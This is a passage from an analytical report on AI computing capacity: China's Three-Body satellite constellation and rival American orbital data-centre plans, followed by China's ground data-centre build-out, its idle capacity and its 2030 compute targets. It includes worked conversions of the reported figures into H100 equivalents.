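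Xinhua's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) reports the lab's results after nine months of testing. By February 2026, the lab had linked six of the 12 satellites and installed ten AI models. In November 2025, one model surveyed 189 square kilometres of north-west China and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow. Another classifies gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from distant cosmic events, with a reported accuracy of 99 per cent. *中国正在把一座“数据中心”拆开送上太空* (反熵, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that processing such observations in orbit cut the data sent to the ground from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes.

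*三体计算星座* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026), published in the state-run China Youth Daily, describes two more tests. It reports that the constellation detected a fire during routine imaging on 12 November 2025 and marked out the flames and smoke. On 6 February 2026, three satellites shared a water-monitoring task in which they collected and processed the data, passed it between them, ran a model on it and sent the result to Earth. The model found the main bodies of water even though ice covered them. By July the lab had 20 models in orbit.

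ADA Space also ran Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, on the satellites in November 2025. The Vanguard USA's *China's orbital data centers and NASA chief's AI race pitch* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports, puts the time from question to answer at under two minutes. In the longest reported test of the lasers, in July 2026, one pair of satellites stayed connected for just over eight days at distances of up to 1,000 kilometres. Both figures come from HiStarlink, which made the laser terminals.

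All these performance claims come from the developers or Chinese state media, and no independent party has verified them, though the launch itself is not in doubt. Jonathan McDowell, a Harvard astronomer and historian of spaceflight, told TRT World at the time that the launch was the first substantial flight test of the networking that orbital data centres would need. The constellation has since attracted agreements with Tencent and the Shanghai Meteorological Bureau, but the published results are still demonstrations. Wang Jian said in July 2026 that nobody who saw the invention of electricity could have foreseen the washing machine, so there was no need to hurry to decide what the constellation was for.

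### Two plans that reports often merge

Zhejiang Lab wants about 100 satellites by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032, according to the Hangzhou government's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development*. ADA Space has a larger plan, the Star-Compute Project, for 2,400 satellites that would run models and 400 that would train them. The company aims to have 1,000 satellites and begin commercial service by 2030, and to complete the network by 2035. Live Science and others reported the two plans as a single fleet of 2,800.

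China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* quotes ADA Space's prospectus for a Hong Kong share listing, which presents the International Telecommunication Union's approval of the orbits and radio frequencies as a milestone, though the approval provides neither funding nor rockets. In February 2026, China in Space expected two more groups of satellites to launch that year, which would have tripled the size of the constellation. By late July, the lab and its partners had added two satellites, one carrying a graphics processor from the Chinese company MetaX and the other running weather models. To reach 100 satellites by the end of 2027, the partners would have to launch about 86 more in 17 months.

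Other groups in China have announced constellations too. *China targets new space-based computing network* (Ling, 2026) lists Xingshu, a plan for about 1,000 satellites from Fudan University and a Shanghai company, and Tiansuan, a 300-satellite network led by the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Eight of Tiansuan's satellites had been launched at the time of the article.

### How much computing power is in orbit

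Reports disagree about the constellation's capacity, both now and when complete. The first discrepancy is within the specifications themselves:

12 × 744 TOPS = 8,928 TOPS ≈ 8.9 POPS

The lab's total is only 5 POPS, which implies an average of about 417 TOPS per satellite. Many reports apply a figure of 744 TOPS to every satellite, but Li Chao gave it in his talk as the highest for any one satellite, which may explain the lower total.

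In May 2026, Global Times put the constellation's computing capacity at 50 petaflops, ten times the lab's figure, citing China's state television. Li Chao gave 5 POPS on 28 May, and the Hangzhou government's page still listed that figure in July. The constellation had not grown nearly enough between these reports to explain the difference, so the 50-petaflop figure is probably a mistake.

Reported figures for the constellation's planned total computing power differ by a factor of 100. On launch day, Wang Jian gave it as 1,000 POPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, in China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025). Xinhua later reported 100 quintillion (10²⁰). The discrepancy probably comes from translation. The report of Li Chao's talk gives the goal as 100 *yi-yi*. *Yi* is Chinese for 10⁸, so this means 100 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁸, but a translator who took *yi-yi*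 to mean a quintillion would get 100 quintillion. The report also writes the goal as "1E", or one exaflop, which matches Wang's figure.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits. If the lab's figures are also for 8 bits, which is usual for figures in TOPS, the conversion is:

5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 chips

The table does the same for the other figures. Its last column shows how long a training run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 3, would take in each case if every processor ran continuously at full speed.

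| Reported capacity | Operations per second | H100s at 8 bits | Time to train Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In orbit, according to the lab | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 | 2,900 years |
| In orbit, according to Global Times | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 25 | 290 years |
| Planned, 1,000 POPS | 10¹⁸ | 500 | 15 years |
| Planned, 100 quintillion | 10²⁰ | 50,000 | 53 days |

On the same assumption, Colossus as it stood in March 2025 would take about 13 days. The estimate for the satellites is optimistic. At the 40 per cent of peak speed that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs, the satellites would take about 7,300 years, not 2,900. Much training still uses 16-bit arithmetic, which would roughly double the time again. The calculation also assumes that processors on separate spacecraft work as one machine and do nothing else.

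Some early reports greatly overstated the constellation's computing power. TRT World wrote that the constellation would have nearly 600 times the computing power of El Capitan, the American government's fastest supercomputer. The article gave El Capitan's speed as 1.72 petaflops, but the correct figure is 1.72 exaflops, which is a thousand times higher. The completed constellation would be slower than El Capitan even with the satellites measured at lower precision, which gives higher speeds.

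The method used earlier to estimate the upper limit of a programme's effect gives a very small result here. If OpenAI had received all 5 POPS at the end of 2025, it would have been about half a minute ahead of schedule. The full 1,000 POPS would have put it less than two hours ahead. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents on the ground at that time, so the constellation makes a negligible difference to China's capacity too.

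Mediasat's *China plans to laser-link 1,000+ satellites into an orbital supercomputer* (2026) describes a newer and much larger Chinese plan, Space.IDC, which the companies STAR.VISION and Dongfang Xinglian unveiled in September 2026. They intend to have about 1,080 satellites in orbit by 2035, including more than 360 that would supply computing power for tasks such as training. The largest type would perform 460 to 1,000 petaflops and have 140 kilowatts of solar panels. If all 360 were of that type and the figures are for 8-bit operations, together they would equal roughly 84,000 to 180,000 H100s. The upper estimate is a little less than Colossus had in March 2025, ten years before the satellites are due to be in orbit.

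Even this depends on hardware that nobody has flown. A satellite that performs 1,000 petaflops on 140 kilowatts does about 7 trillion operations per second per watt. An H100 does 2.8 trillion at 8 bits, counting only the chip's own power. STAR.VISION has credit agreements worth 10 billion yuan (about $1.49 billion) with two state-owned banks. That is about $1.4 million for each satellite in the full constellation, which is very little to pay for large solar panels, computing power equal to hundreds of processors, and a launch. The companies plan to launch the first test satellite in late 2027.

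### Obstacles to training in orbit

Training needs much faster connections than most other computing. In the usual method, each group of processors works through its own share of the text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results before they start the next step. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one set of changes at 16 bits per parameter comes to:

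405 billion × 16 bits ≈ 6.5 × 10¹² bits

A 100-gigabit link takes about 65 seconds to send these changes once. At 16 million tokens per step, a run on 15 trillion tokens has about 940,000 steps, so the sending alone would take nearly two years. Training over slow links is still possible if developers compress the changes or exchange them less often, but these methods add complications that an operator on the ground can avoid by using cables. A large training run would also need hundreds of links to hold for months, whereas the July 2026 link joined two satellites for eight days. In most proposed orbital data centres, the satellites would therefore fly close together.

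Heat is the obstacle that promoters most often present as an advantage. City News Service's *China-US Competition in Frontier Tech Lifts Off into Space Orbit* refers to "the natural chill of space". But a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away from a chip, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the most that a surface at temperature T, in kelvin, can radiate:

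watts per square metre = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

At 300 kelvin (27°C), a panel radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each face. A 140-kilowatt satellite would therefore need roughly 150 square metres of panel radiating from both faces, which engineers could plausibly build. The servers and network of Colossus, at about 284 megawatts, would need about 310,000 square metres. Sunlight and heat from the Earth would increase both areas. Hotter panels would reduce them, since radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, but the chips would also have to run hotter.

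Radiation can corrupt calculations and damage electronics, and Zhao notes that satellites need specially hardened parts and plans for failures. Hardened parts add cost. Technicians can replace a broken chip in a data centre within hours, but they can't reach one in orbit, and an inspector checking compliance with an agreement would have the same problem. Zhao says satellites usually last 5 to 10 years, after which the operator has to launch a replacement.

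### Why satellites should process their own data

These obstacles matter little for the work the Three-Body satellites do. A trained model that detects fires in photographs needs one or two processors and little power, and it doesn't have to exchange data with other satellites at every step.

Capacity to send data to the ground is also short. Li Chao told the Hangzhou government's news page that users can make effective use of less than 10 per cent of satellite data, and that processing can take hours or days. He estimated that one Earth-observation satellite can produce 0.1 petabytes (800 terabits) a day. In January 2026, a Chinese Academy of Sciences satellite sent 12.7 terabits to Earth by laser in 108 seconds, which is very fast for such a link. A satellite producing as much data as Li estimated would need 63 such sessions a day, but a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth only about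 15 times a day, and cloud can block the laser.

Li has a stake in the argument, and more ground stations or relay satellites would also ease the shortage. But sending a few kilobytes of results instead of raw images reduces transmission enough to justify some processing in orbit, whatever the exact figures. Speed is another reason. 汪 and 盛 report that a weather model on one of the satellites launched in July could cut the time to produce a forecast from hours to minutes. A satellite can also detect that cloud has obscured its image and schedule another attempt before anyone on the ground has seen it.

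This work is useful to weather forecasters, astronomers and emergency services, but it does not help produce the next frontier model. Developers trained Qwen3 on the ground before sending it into orbit.

### The American projects

SpaceX, by contrast, wants to move ordinary data-centre work off the Earth. On 30 January 2026, it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to one million of them, and asked it to waive its usual deployment deadlines. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses all the energy of its star. Two other companies soon followed. In March, FCC chairman Brendan Carr cited plans for 88,000 orbital data centres from the start-up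 Starcloud and 51,000 from Blue Origin (Carr, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026).

The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation, which the company calls Starmind, on 25 November 2026. The licence does contain deadlines, as Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) explains. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, half a million by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. Between the second and third deadlines, it would have to add an average of 365 satellites every day. Its existing network has just over 11,000. Amazon, which operates a rival network, told the FCC that the full deployment could take centuries, according to Mathur, in *Data centres in space?*

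The approval is also incomplete because the FCC has not accepted SpaceX's plan for disposing of satellites above 600 kilometres, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Gets FCC Approval To Launch 1 Million Satellites* (Anirban, 2026), a summary of press reports. SpaceX wanted to move some old satellites to other orbits around the Earth or the Sun, but the FCC refused to waive its rule that satellites in low orbit must re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their mission.

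Starmind is privately funded, with the government's permission and public support. The closest thing to an operating orbital data centre is Starcloud's satellite, which launched in November 2025 with one H100. At 8-bit precision, that chip is about 2.7 times as fast as the processors on the best Three-Body satellite and about two-fifths as fast as the entire constellation. China's lead is therefore in the number of satellites and the links between them. China in Space disputes Starcloud's claim that it was the first to train an AI model in orbit, because ADA Space had reported doing so on a test satellite in September 2024.

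Under Project Suncatcher, Google and the imaging company Planet plan to launch two prototype satellites carrying Google's TPUs by early 2027. *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, states that Google operated a processor in orbit in October 2026. This seems inconsistent with the planned date, unless the processor flew on another spacecraft. Nvidia has backed Starcloud and agreed to supply SpaceX with a version of its Vera Rubin processors designed for space. Elon Musk has promised the first Starmind launch for late 2027.

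### What it would cost

Supporters of orbital computing point first to solar power, because a satellite in a *sun-synchronous* orbit, which keeps a constant angle to the Sun, can stay in daylight almost all the time. AFP reports that its panels collect energy eight times as efficiently as panels on the ground. *China's SpaceX moment?* (Luciew, 2026) quotes Antonio Gracias, an early SpaceX investor, as saying in July 2026 that orbital data centres take the cost of power "down to basically zero". Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times expect orbital computing to make economic sense once launches cost about $200 a kilogram. They think running costs over ten years could fall to 5 per cent of those on the ground.

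Electricity is too small a part of the total cost for free power to make computing cheaper in orbit. China in Space gives an estimate of $51 billion to put one gigawatt of computing in space, compared with $16 billion on Earth. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at 6 cents each costs about $530 million. Free power would therefore take more than 60 years to pay back the $35 billion difference, or more than 30 if electricity cost twice as much, and the satellites last ten years at most. The same objection applies to the figure of 5 per cent for running costs, because most of the money goes on building and launching the satellites.

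Plans for orbital data centres depend on cheaper launches and satellites. SpaceX is counting on Starship, a fully reusable rocket still in development, to carry millions of tons a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, have said that the economics do not work yet. Altman also said that broken parts would be hard to replace. Both run companies that depend on data centres on the ground, but SpaceX was almost as cautious with its own investors before its share listing in June 2026, when it told them that orbital data centres relied on "unproven" technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability".

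The better argument for building in orbit is that building on Earth may become too slow. A company with customers waiting loses money every month it spends on permits and grid connections, and may gladly pay more for capacity it can get sooner. That argument will be weak if the satellites are late, and Starmind will have one satellite in 2033 if it only just meets its deadlines.

### Whether the Americans were responding to China

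Little in the timing suggests that China's launch prompted the American projects. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has been sending computers to the International Space Station with NASA since 2017. Starcloud had published its plans by about the time of ADA Space's test in September 2024. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress about data centres' rising demand for power on 9 April 2025, five weeks before the Three-Body launch. He had recently bought control of a rocket company, and has proposed putting data centres in orbit. As late as February 2026, after SpaceX had filed its application, China in Space complained that enthusiasts in America had ignored what Chinese companies were doing.

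SpaceX's case to the regulator was about energy and land. The executive summary of its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) cites solar power, speed of construction and the demand for AI computing, and does not mention China. The opening argument adds that the project would place less demand on land and the electricity grid, and refers once to American leadership in AI and space. SpaceX may have had reasons to leave out motives that would reflect less well on it. China in Space suggests that the company may have wanted to raise interest in its share listing, which would also be a commercial motive.

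Local opposition to data centres has grown. In a Fox News poll in the summer of 2026, 70 per cent of voters opposed building AI data centres in their own area. In October, the trade publication DCD reported that a Virginia state senator had proposed a three-year moratorium on data centres. DCD's *Orbital data centers?* suggests that strategic priorities may be strengthening demand for computing in orbit, amid a good deal of marketing.

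China appears mainly in arguments for government favour. In May 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asked the FCC for a licensing process designed for new kinds of space business (FDD 2026). It argued that American entrepreneurs already face growing competition from China and Russia, and that old federal procedures should not hold them back as well. In July, after China had recovered a reusable rocket, Gracias said that regulation was the only obstacle to an American victory. As an investor, he stood to gain if that regulation was removed.

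NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, made the broadest version of the argument in late August, when he told an interviewer that the United States should put its data centres in orbit, use the "free fusion reactor" of the Sun, and so win both the space race and the AI race. Like SpaceX, he gave land, water and the grid as practical reasons. When the FCC approved Starmind in November, Carr called data centres essential to America's leadership in superintelligence.

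The race narrative may have helped SpaceX get its licence, or get it sooner. But Carr had already defended the company's plans against Amazon's criticism in March, and his agency was considering applications from several American companies that had their own reasons to build. No one has identified a satellite that an American company ordered because of the Three-Body launch. If Starmind eventually speeds up frontier AI, the most likely causes are demand for computing and a shortage of places to build.

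Journalists on both sides have nevertheless described the field as a contest. *AI's next frontier?* (Ng, 2026), a report from Beijing for Singapore's Business Times, had a headline about China and the US looking to space "in the computing race". The same month, City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, called the field the next phase of a geopolitical race. People in China have also used the idea of a contest to claim success and to ask for help. Li Chao told his audience in May 2026 that China had gone from follower to leader in space computing. In June, Wang Shangguang, dean of computer science at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, called the Chinese sector "small, weak and fragmented" and asked for central bodies to coordinate it so that China could catch up. His university leads the Tiansuan constellation, which would probably benefit from such coordination.

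## China's data centres on the ground and the national computing network

China's data centres on the ground have about a million times the AI computing power of the Three-Body satellites. Since February 2022, the central government has tried to steer their construction through the *East Data, West Computing* (东数西算) programme, under which data centres in the west process data from the crowded east. The building boom that followed left many machines idle, and the government has since been trying to get more use out of them.

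### The plan to move computing west

The programme set up eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres in 14 provinces and cities, according to Ginger River Review, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy writing. Four of the hubs are around large cities: Beijing; Shanghai; Guangzhou and Shenzhen; and, inland, Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are in the poorer and more remote regions of Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

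In 2022, about 80 per cent of China's computing power was in the east and 70 per cent of its renewable energy was in the west. Western wind and solar farms often produce more power than the grid can take, and the colder climate makes cooling cheaper. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for some western solar power, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. Western data centres would take work that can wait, while eastern centres would keep tasks that need an instant answer.

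Cheap electricity matters less for AI than planners assumed. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning body, justified the programme by saying that electricity can make up 70 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. But most of the money for an AI data centre goes on chips and construction. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* puts electricity at about 5 per cent of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt facility. Even the largest price difference The Strategist gives would then save very little:

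5% × (0.43 − 0.19) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 3% of the total cost

Extra transmission charges or a shortage of technicians could easily cancel that. In 2021, 87.5 per cent of China's data-centre specialists worked in the north, east and south of the country.

ChinaTalk argues that most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities instead. It ranks Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, first among provinces by computing capacity, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. However, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) maps the largest clusters and finds them concentrated in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Both can be right if the west has a few very large sites and the east has many smaller ones. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 exaflops of computing power, according to an article by 廉 (2026) on the website of China's statistics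 bureau. Shanghai had 100 exaflops of AI computing power in July 2025.

### The boom of 2023 and 2024

Local officials wanted data centres because they add to a region's economic output and to the standing of whoever brought them there, so local governments offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks. Shaanxi was not one of the chosen regions, but it built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. National goals also rewarded size. In its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set yearly targets for 2023 to 2025. The 2025 target was 300 exaflops in total, with 35 per cent of it for AI (刘, 2024, *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*).

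Chinese companies rushed to develop their own language models, and investors assumed that anyone who owned AI chips would make money. In 2023, some buyers paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices. Developers announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Far fewer were finished. The state-run Science and Technology Daily counted nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in late 2024, and nearly 400 more under construction or planned.

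ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarises the business magazine Caijing's attempt to work out who was paying. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course to invest more than 130 billion yuan in 2024. The state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan on computing. Local governments and their companies had put at least 27.5 billion yuan into AI computing centres by October. Their share was about 11 per cent of the recorded total, though their figures are the least complete. Huawei and ByteDance are missing because they do not publish comparable accounts.

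### How much capacity was idle

The most widely repeated figure is that up to 80 per cent of China's new computing capacity was unused. MIT Technology Review brought it to foreign readers in March 2025, taking it from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, without explaining how it was measured. Other outlets then repeated it, including Tom's Hardware in *China's AI data center boom goes bust*. The figure is an upper limit for newly built capacity, so it cannot be used as a national average.

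The Chinese trade publication TMTPost offers something closer to a count. It estimates that China's AI computing centres supplied 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024, where a card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, and that customers used 560 million of them. That is a utilisation of about a third. The half-year had 4,368 hours, so the number of idle chips at any time was on average:

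(1.7 billion − 560 million) ÷ 4,368 ≈ 260,000

No cloud company rents out every chip all the time. TMTPost considers 40 to 60 per cent utilisation reasonable for a public cloud service, so a third is poor but much less alarming than a comparison with 100 per cent suggests. The one-third figure is also a single estimate from before DeepSeek's R1 model increased demand in early 2025.

Individual centres did much worse. Science and Technology Daily described one that a western city had built more than 20 kilometres outside town. Less than half of its planned equipment had been installed, and less than 30 per cent of the installed capacity was in use, so the centre was using under 15 per cent of its planned capacity. A claim that 80 per cent of planned capacity was idle could therefore be accurate, but only for the worst centres.

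Officials acknowledge the problem. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, wrote in November 2025 that use varied greatly between centres and was lowest at those led by local governments and state investment companies.

Good computing power was scarce despite the surplus, partly because buyers had scattered their chips. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, distinguishes true clusters of 10,000 chips from "fake" ones, which are spread over several sites, and "pseudo" ones, whose chips are in one building but cannot work together on a single model. Developers can train a large model only on a true cluster. Chinese-made chips were also harder to use, because most software had been written for Nvidia's.

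Demand also changed in 2024, as many companies gave up training their own models once the leading models had pulled ahead. TMTPost reports that only about a tenth of the 188 models the government had approved by October 2024 were still in active training, though ChinaTalk warns that this figure has no stated source. Use of finished models was growing fast, but not yet enough to fill the centres.

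### The case for building early

Cloud companies and telecoms operators told Caijing that capacity was "sufficient in the short term, but insufficient in the long term". Some of their engineers expected the surplus to last only until mid-2025. The growth in AI use supports their view. Baidu's models processed 250 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and a trillion in August. By July 2026, China as a whole was processing several hundred trillion a day, according to the statistics bureau spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

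Some state-backed centres are also busy. CAICT reports that utilisation is over 80 per cent at a centre in Ningbo, and that another in Lichuan, a small mountain city in Hubei, was 80 per cent full within three months of launching a service that ran DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose these as success stories, so they do not indicate how a typical centre performs, but they show that a local centre can find customers for inference.

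Ma makes a different case for the programme, based on energy. China's five-year energy plan of June 2026 treats computing as demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar power, and provides for direct connections between data centres and clean power plants. A western data centre that is a mediocre investment in AI can therefore still benefit the government if it uses electricity that would otherwise be wasted. But an idle centre uses little electricity, so this argument also depends on finding customers.

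Some of the new data centres were out of date before they were fully running. If demand arrives three years late, it may still fill the buildings, but the owners will probably have to buy new chips first. This weakens the comparison supporters often make with China's railways, which were also built ahead of demand but last for decades. Poor regions also took on debts. The Strategist reports that Guizhou, one of the programme's showcases, has not made a profit on its data centres.

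### Pooling the surplus

The central government first tried to slow construction. The NDRC stopped approving energy quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for those in the eight hubs that used Huawei chips, and set a minimum utilisation of 60 per cent. The government also ruled out new large centres in cities where existing ones were less than half used. Xi Jinping asked at a party meeting whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

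The government also planned to connect scattered centres and sell their spare capacity, and several cities already run exchanges that do this. Shanghai's offered more than 18,000 petaflops by July 2025, from state operators, private cloud companies and centres as far away as Xinjiang. The exchange in Wuxi, near Shanghai, links 20 centres with a combined 3,555 petaflops, equal to about 3,600 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations. It had served only 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan (about $3.5 million) of computing, or less than $1,000 per H100-equivalent, though CAICT presents it as a success.

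In June 2026, the press reported a much larger plan. The NDRC was drafting a proposal to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, which would link the country's centres into one grid by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology, including the chips. The plan was a draft, so it does not show that any money had been committed. Spread evenly, the spending would be $59 billion a year, about 6 per cent of the nearly $1 trillion that the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

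The same month, MIIT published guidelines on the network itself. Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* reports that the guidelines call for faster long-distance cables between the hubs and set a 2028 goal of giving more than 75 per cent of city-level areas access to computing within a millisecond. In October, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an integrated national computing network, giving the project backing from the highest level of the party and government.

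A week later, on 16 October, Xi visited Ulanqab, a city in the Inner Mongolia hub. He praised the growth of computing powered by clean energy, but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, a Chinese term for rivalry that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone. Two months earlier, the energy company Envision had opened a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, slightly more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

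Pooling data centres works best for inference, because separate centres can process separate requests. Training one model across several centres is much harder, because the machines must keep exchanging results. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist, argued in the party journal Qiushi that better networks could compensate for China's lack of advanced chips. He wrote that losing 1 per cent of data packets on a traditional network brings transmission almost to a halt. He cited a test in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training at one site. China Unicom has reported 95 per cent efficiency over 300 kilometres.

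These results come from people who build such networks, and each test used carefully prepared links. Dozens of small centres with different chips and ordinary connections would be much less efficient. Even a perfect network could add only the capacity that is now idle, which includes many slower or older chips.

### The 2030 target

In September 2026, MIIT set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030. The plan includes clusters of 100,000 or more chips. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports planned spending of 3.8 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030, while ServerNews, a Russian trade site, gives 3.7 trillion. Both figures cover all information infrastructure, including telecoms networks, so neither is a budget for AI alone.

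The official figures are easier to judge as numbers of H100s:

| Date | AI computing power (exaflops) | Growth over a year earlier | H100s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | not comparable | 0.8 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 177% | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 146% | 2.6 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | | 9.9 million |

CAICT states that the June 2025 figure of 788 exaflops is for 16-bit operations. Reports of the later figures omit the precision, but growth of 177 per cent from 788 gives almost exactly 2,185, so MIIT probably still counts at 16 bits. The official figure for June 2024 was 76 exaflops. A tenfold rise in one year is hard to believe after growth of 65 per cent the year before, so officials most likely switched from a higher precision to 16 bits. Putting the 2024 figure in the same series will therefore greatly overstate China's growth.

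An independent estimate gives some reason to trust the newer figures. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing power at 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, up 87.9 per cent from 2025. That implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025, equal to about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI's count from chip sales, which omits smuggled chips, is roughly a million at the end of 2025. Both figures for the whole country are below the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI alone.

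News reports describe the 2030 target as a quadrupling. The September figure comes from Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*, and the end of 2030 is four and a quarter years after it, so the target requires annual growth of:

(9,800 ÷ 2,592)^(1 ÷ 4.25) − 1 ≈ 37%

Capacity grew 146 per cent over the past year. At that pace, China would reach its target of quadrupling capacity in about 18 months, early in 2028. The target therefore implies a sharp slowdown in growth. Growth has already begun to slow, with capacity rising 19 per cent between June and September 2026, an annual rate of about 98 per cent.

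In absolute terms, however, China would have to build slightly faster than it does now to meet the target. It added about 1,540 exaflops in the year to September 2026 and would need to add about 1,700 a year until the end of 2030. MIIT may also have set a target it expects to beat. IDC and Inspur project 10,524 exaflops for 2030, although Inspur sells servers and gains from optimism about demand.

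Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of the China Center for Information Industry Development, another state institute, expects inference to take 85 per cent of China's AI computing power by 2030. That would leave about 1,470 exaflops, or the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, for all the country's developers, universities and companies to share for training and experiments.

### Whose machines train China's leading models

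The Chinese models closest to the frontier come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Where the cluster used to train a model is known, it generally belongs to a company. CAICT reports that Alibaba trained the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, using its own cluster of more than 10,000 chips. Baidu has built a cluster from its own Kunlun chips that can train several large models at once. ByteDance's cloud business builds some data centres itself and others with partners, including in Inner Mongolia, which has a national computing hub, so a company's cluster can be in a hub without being a state project.

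The technical report for V3, a model from DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, gives the training cluster as 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. TMTPost's figures put the average number of idle chips in the first half of the same year at 260,000, more than 100 times as many. Yet DeepSeek's chief executive has said repeatedly that a lack of computing power holds the company back. Many of the idle chips were probably too slow or too scattered to help. But if even a few thousand were good Nvidia chips that speculators and local governments had outbid developers to get, the boom may have slowed China's best laboratories.

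The position of Moonshot and Z.ai is less clear. A start-up can rent chips from a cloud company, which may lease space in a building that a local government paid for, and no one could tell this from the finished model.

State-owned telecoms operators have trained large models on their own machines. China Telecom used a cluster of Chinese-made chips in Shanghai for its Xingchen models, the largest of which has a trillion parameters. China Mobile trained Jiutian, with 200 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. If every parameter was used for every token, the run took:

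6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is close to the estimate for GPT-4, so state-owned machines in China can support training at what was frontier scale in 2023. But neither operator is usually counted among China's leading developers, and both trained these models for their own businesses.

Most of the centres that local governments built are far too small to train large models. CAICT considers 100 petaflops, roughly the capacity of 100 H100s, enough for a small or medium-sized centre. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a centre of that size would need about six years to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model. Local centres instead adapt existing models to particular industries and run them for nearby customers. The centre in Hangzhou offers smaller versions of DeepSeek's models and has helped to produce more than 30 specialised models. The 400-petaflop centre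 in Wuhan works on applications such as satellite imagery and traffic.

CAICT wrote its report to promote the value of these local centres, so it had strong reason to mention any leading model trained at one. But all its examples of large-scale pre-training come from telecoms operators and technology companies. This is good evidence that local centres have contributed little to frontier training, though a leading developer may still have rented one for experiments or inference.

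The Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a state-funded network with computing nodes in more than 20 cities. Tens of thousands of researchers use its platform, according to the People's Daily article *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*.

### Vouchers, cheap power and rented capacity

State money can reach developers who don't use state-owned computers. Since 2023, cities and provinces have issued *compute vouchers*, which cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for its computing and AI industries, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for vouchers to use AI models. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, subsidises both computing and electricity and has a 2 billion yuan fund, of which it had invested 1.085 billion by June 2026, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

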